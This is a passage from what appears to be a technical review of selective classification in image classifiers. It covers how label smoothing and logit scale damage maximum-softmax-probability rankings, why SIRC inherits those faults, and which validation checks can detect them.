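SIRC is designed to preserve the ranking of its primary score, so it also preserves that ranking's faults. In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) clearly improved on MSP for 58 of 84 pretrained ImageNet classifiers without retraining. For the other 26, nothing they tried gave a noticeable improvement.

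The worst case was EfficientNet-V2-XL, a very accurate network. A large ViT could reach an error rate of 2% while accepting 61.9% of its inputs. EfficientNet-V2-XL could not get below 5% at any coverage with maximum softmax probability (MSP), and its error rate rose again when the threshold became very strict, because some of its most confident predictions were wrong.

Cattelan and Silva repaired the ranking by normalising the logits. For logits v with mean m, the new confidence score is

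max over k of (v_k − m) / ‖v − m‖_p, where ‖u‖_p = (|u_1|^p + … + |u_K|^p)^(1/p).

The score's single setting, p, comes from a search on labelled in-distribution images, and fewer than 500 are enough on ImageNet. With this score, EfficientNet-V2-XL reached a 2% error rate at 55.3% coverage. Its normalized AURC, which is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one, improved from 0.44 to 0.17. For VGG16, an older and less accurate network, it worsened from 0.18 to 0.20. Cattelan and Silva therefore recommend going back to MSP whenever the validation images show no improvement.

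They found that the networks whose rankings they could repair tended to assign lower probabilities overall, though they had expected overconfidence to be the cause. They suspected the cause was training methods that replace definite labels with softer ones, such as label smoothing and Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels.

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, tested the effect of label smoothing, which moves a share ε of each label's probability to all the classes equally. With 1,000 classes and ε = 0.1, the target for the right class is 0.9001 instead of 1, and every other class gets 0.0001. They trained a ResNet-50 and a ViT on ImageNet from scratch and changed only ε. Smoothing consistently worsened the ranking of errors, and more smoothing worsened it further. None of the smoothed networks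 could accept more than a negligible share of images at a 1% error rate.

The cause lies in how smoothing changes the training signal. Compared with ordinary cross-entropy, it adds a downward push on the largest logit equal to

ε × (q − 1/K),

where q is the true probability that the predicted class is right. With ε = 0.1, the push is about 0.095 when q is 95% and 0.04 when q is 40%. The network therefore learns to hold back its confidence more on predictions that are likely to be right than on those likely to be wrong. Among smoothed predictions with the same MSP, misclassified images tended to have a higher top logit than correctly classified ones. Without smoothing, the two groups had similar top logits.

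This also explains why normalising the logits helps. Suppose the two largest logits are 10 and 8 for one image and 6 and 4 for another, and the remaining logits are negligible. Both images have an MSP of 0.88, but with p = 5 their normalised scores are 0.945 and 0.976. The image with higher logits gets the lower score, and in a smoothed network higher logits are a sign of error. In networks trained without smoothing, high logits do not indicate error, and Xia and colleagues found that normalisation made little difference.

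Smoothing did more damage on images unlike the training data. Xia and colleagues mixed ImageNet photographs with sketches of the same classes and accepted the most confident 10%. The network trained without smoothing made 168 errors among about 9,100 accepted images. Networks trained with smoothing made 470 errors at ε = 0.1, 296 of them on sketches, and 905 at ε = 0.3. Because the sketches belong to known classes, these results do not show how smoothing affects novel inputs, which Xia and colleagues leave open.

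Softmax scores can also rank inputs badly because of the overall scale of the logits. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, point out that multiplying all logits by a positive constant leaves every predicted class unchanged but can change how MSP ranks the inputs. For example, an input with logits 2, 1, −3 and −3 has an MSP of 0.72, while one with logits 2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 has an MSP of 0.60. Multiplying all the logits by four changes the MSPs to 0.982 and 0.993, which reverses the order. The gap between the two largest logits ranks the second input higher in both cases. Liang and colleagues found scores based on such gaps more reliable than softmax scores when errors, novel inputs and altered images of known classes occur together.

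### Does label smoothing explain the DeiT-B result?

DeiT-B's standard training recipe uses label smoothing with ε = 0.1, along with Mixup and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another and mixes their labels, according to *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020). Xia and colleagues list DeiT among the networks trained with label smoothing that seem to rank their errors worse than their accuracy would suggest. If Li and colleagues used a network trained this way, a damaged softmax ranking could have contributed to SIRC's losses, but none of these papers tests this hypothesis.

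Adding a secondary score may have made matters worse because smoothing squeezes confident predictions into a narrow range. A poor MSP ranking would not by itself explain the harm. SIRC multiplies 1 − MSP by a factor that depends on the secondary score, so whether it reverses the order of two inputs depends on the ratio of their 1 − MSP values. Without smoothing, two confident predictions might have MSPs of 0.99 and 0.999, which gives a ratio of ten. With smoothing, they might have MSPs of 0.90 and 0.91, which gives a ratio of only 1.11. If the more confident input's secondary score is one standard deviation below the mean and the other's is one above, SIRC's multipliers are 1.135 and 1.018. That is just enough to reverse the smoothed pair, even though both secondary scores are ordinary. The unsmoothed pair easily keeps its order because its ratio is much larger.

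Smoothing could hurt entropy even more. In a prediction that matches the smoothed target, the 999 wrong classes contribute about 0.92 of the total entropy of 1.01. Small changes in how the network spreads probability over irrelevant classes could then affect entropy more than real doubt between two likely classes. Entropy was indeed worse than MSP on EfficientNet-V2-XL, with a scaled AURC of 0.60 compared with 0.44. However, Xia and colleagues found that smoothing degraded MSP, entropy and DOCTOR similarly, so this would not account for the whole gap on DeiT-B.

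The energy score depends heavily on the largest logit. In Li and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-100 with near novel inputs, its AURC is 205.8, close to MSP's 202.6. On DeiT-B, it is 355.9, compared with 241.4 for MSP. We would expect this larger gap if DeiT-B's errors had unusually high top logits.

The norm and the residual may instead be unsuited to DeiT-B's features. The plug-in rule used the same two secondary scores and also lost to MSP. Training a DeiT-B without smoothing and running SIRC on both versions would help to separate the two explanations. Another option is to use the normalised logit score as SIRC's primary score, which must have a maximum, because the normalised score never exceeds 1. This repair could have a drawback, since it lowers confidence when the largest logit is high, and high logits often help to identify familiar inputs.

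Mixed labels do not always harm MSP. In Li and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, CutMix raised accuracy from 77.3% to 77.8% but increased MSP's AURC with near novel inputs from 202 to 258, while Mixup lowered the AURC slightly, to 199. On the CutMix network, adding a second threshold on the KNN distance reduced the best-case AURC from 258 to 217, but adding one on the SIRC score barely changed it. A separate novelty signal can therefore compensate for a damaged MSP in principle, but a score built mainly on that MSP adds little.

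Changing the training recipe can matter more than any blend. Li and colleagues' recipe, SURE+, trains on two kinds of mixed images as well as ordinary ones, uses an optimiser that favours stable solutions, and averages the network's weights over time. With MSP alone, it lowered AURC on CIFAR-100 from 202 to 173 for near inputs and from 368 to 314 for far ones, while SIRC had lowered the near figure by about four. Part of the improvement comes from accuracy rising to 81.7%. The recipe also requires retraining the classifier.

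### Checks on in-distribution validation data

An operator can detect several of these problems with held-out labelled images from the known classes. The primary score is a sensible place to start, because MSP, entropy, the gap between the two largest logits and the normalised logit score can all be compared using logits the network already computes. If normalisation helps a lot, the softmax ranking is faulty, and a blend based on MSP will have the same fault. The training recipe is also worth checking, although Xia and colleagues note that papers on ImageNet networks sometimes use label smoothing without mentioning it.

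The next check, suggested by Xia and Bouganis, is to compare the secondary score on correct and misclassified images. SIRC assumes an AUROC near 50%, and a higher value is harmless. A value well below 50% is a warning because it means misclassified inputs look more familiar than correct ones. The feature norm on DenseNet-121, at 36.9%, would fail this check. Repeating the comparison among images with similar MSPs shows whether the problem remains once the primary score is taken into account.

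Validation images also show whether very low secondary scores are as rare among familiar inputs as SIRC's default settings assume. If 2% of the correct predictions have secondary scores more than three standard deviations below the mean, SIRC will at least double the estimated chance of error for each of them. Xia and Bouganis allow the mean and standard deviation to be computed from either training or validation images. Validation images are safer if the network produces larger norms for its training images.

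The most direct check is to compare how many errors the complete blend and the primary score alone each accept at the intended threshold. This would have exposed the failure that Heng and Soh found when they used SIRC with the feature norm on CLIP. Small differences may be due to chance. If the blend accepts 40 errors that MSP rejects, and rejects 25 that MSP accepts, the net increase is 15 errors with a standard error of about 8 (the square root of 65), so a second validation sample might show almost no difference.

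These counts also show how much the blend must improve on novel inputs to be worthwhile. With equal costs, the share of novel inputs it accepts has to fall by at least

e × ΔF_mis × (1 − p) / p.

If a classifier has a 19% error rate and a blend accepts two percentage points more of its errors, the blend must accept at least 7 percentage points fewer of the novel inputs to break even when 5% of the stream is novel, and 38 points fewer when 1% is novel. Validation images from known classes cannot show whether the blend will meet that threshold. An operator who expects few novel inputs, or mostly ones that resemble the known classes, has good reason to keep plain MSP in this case.
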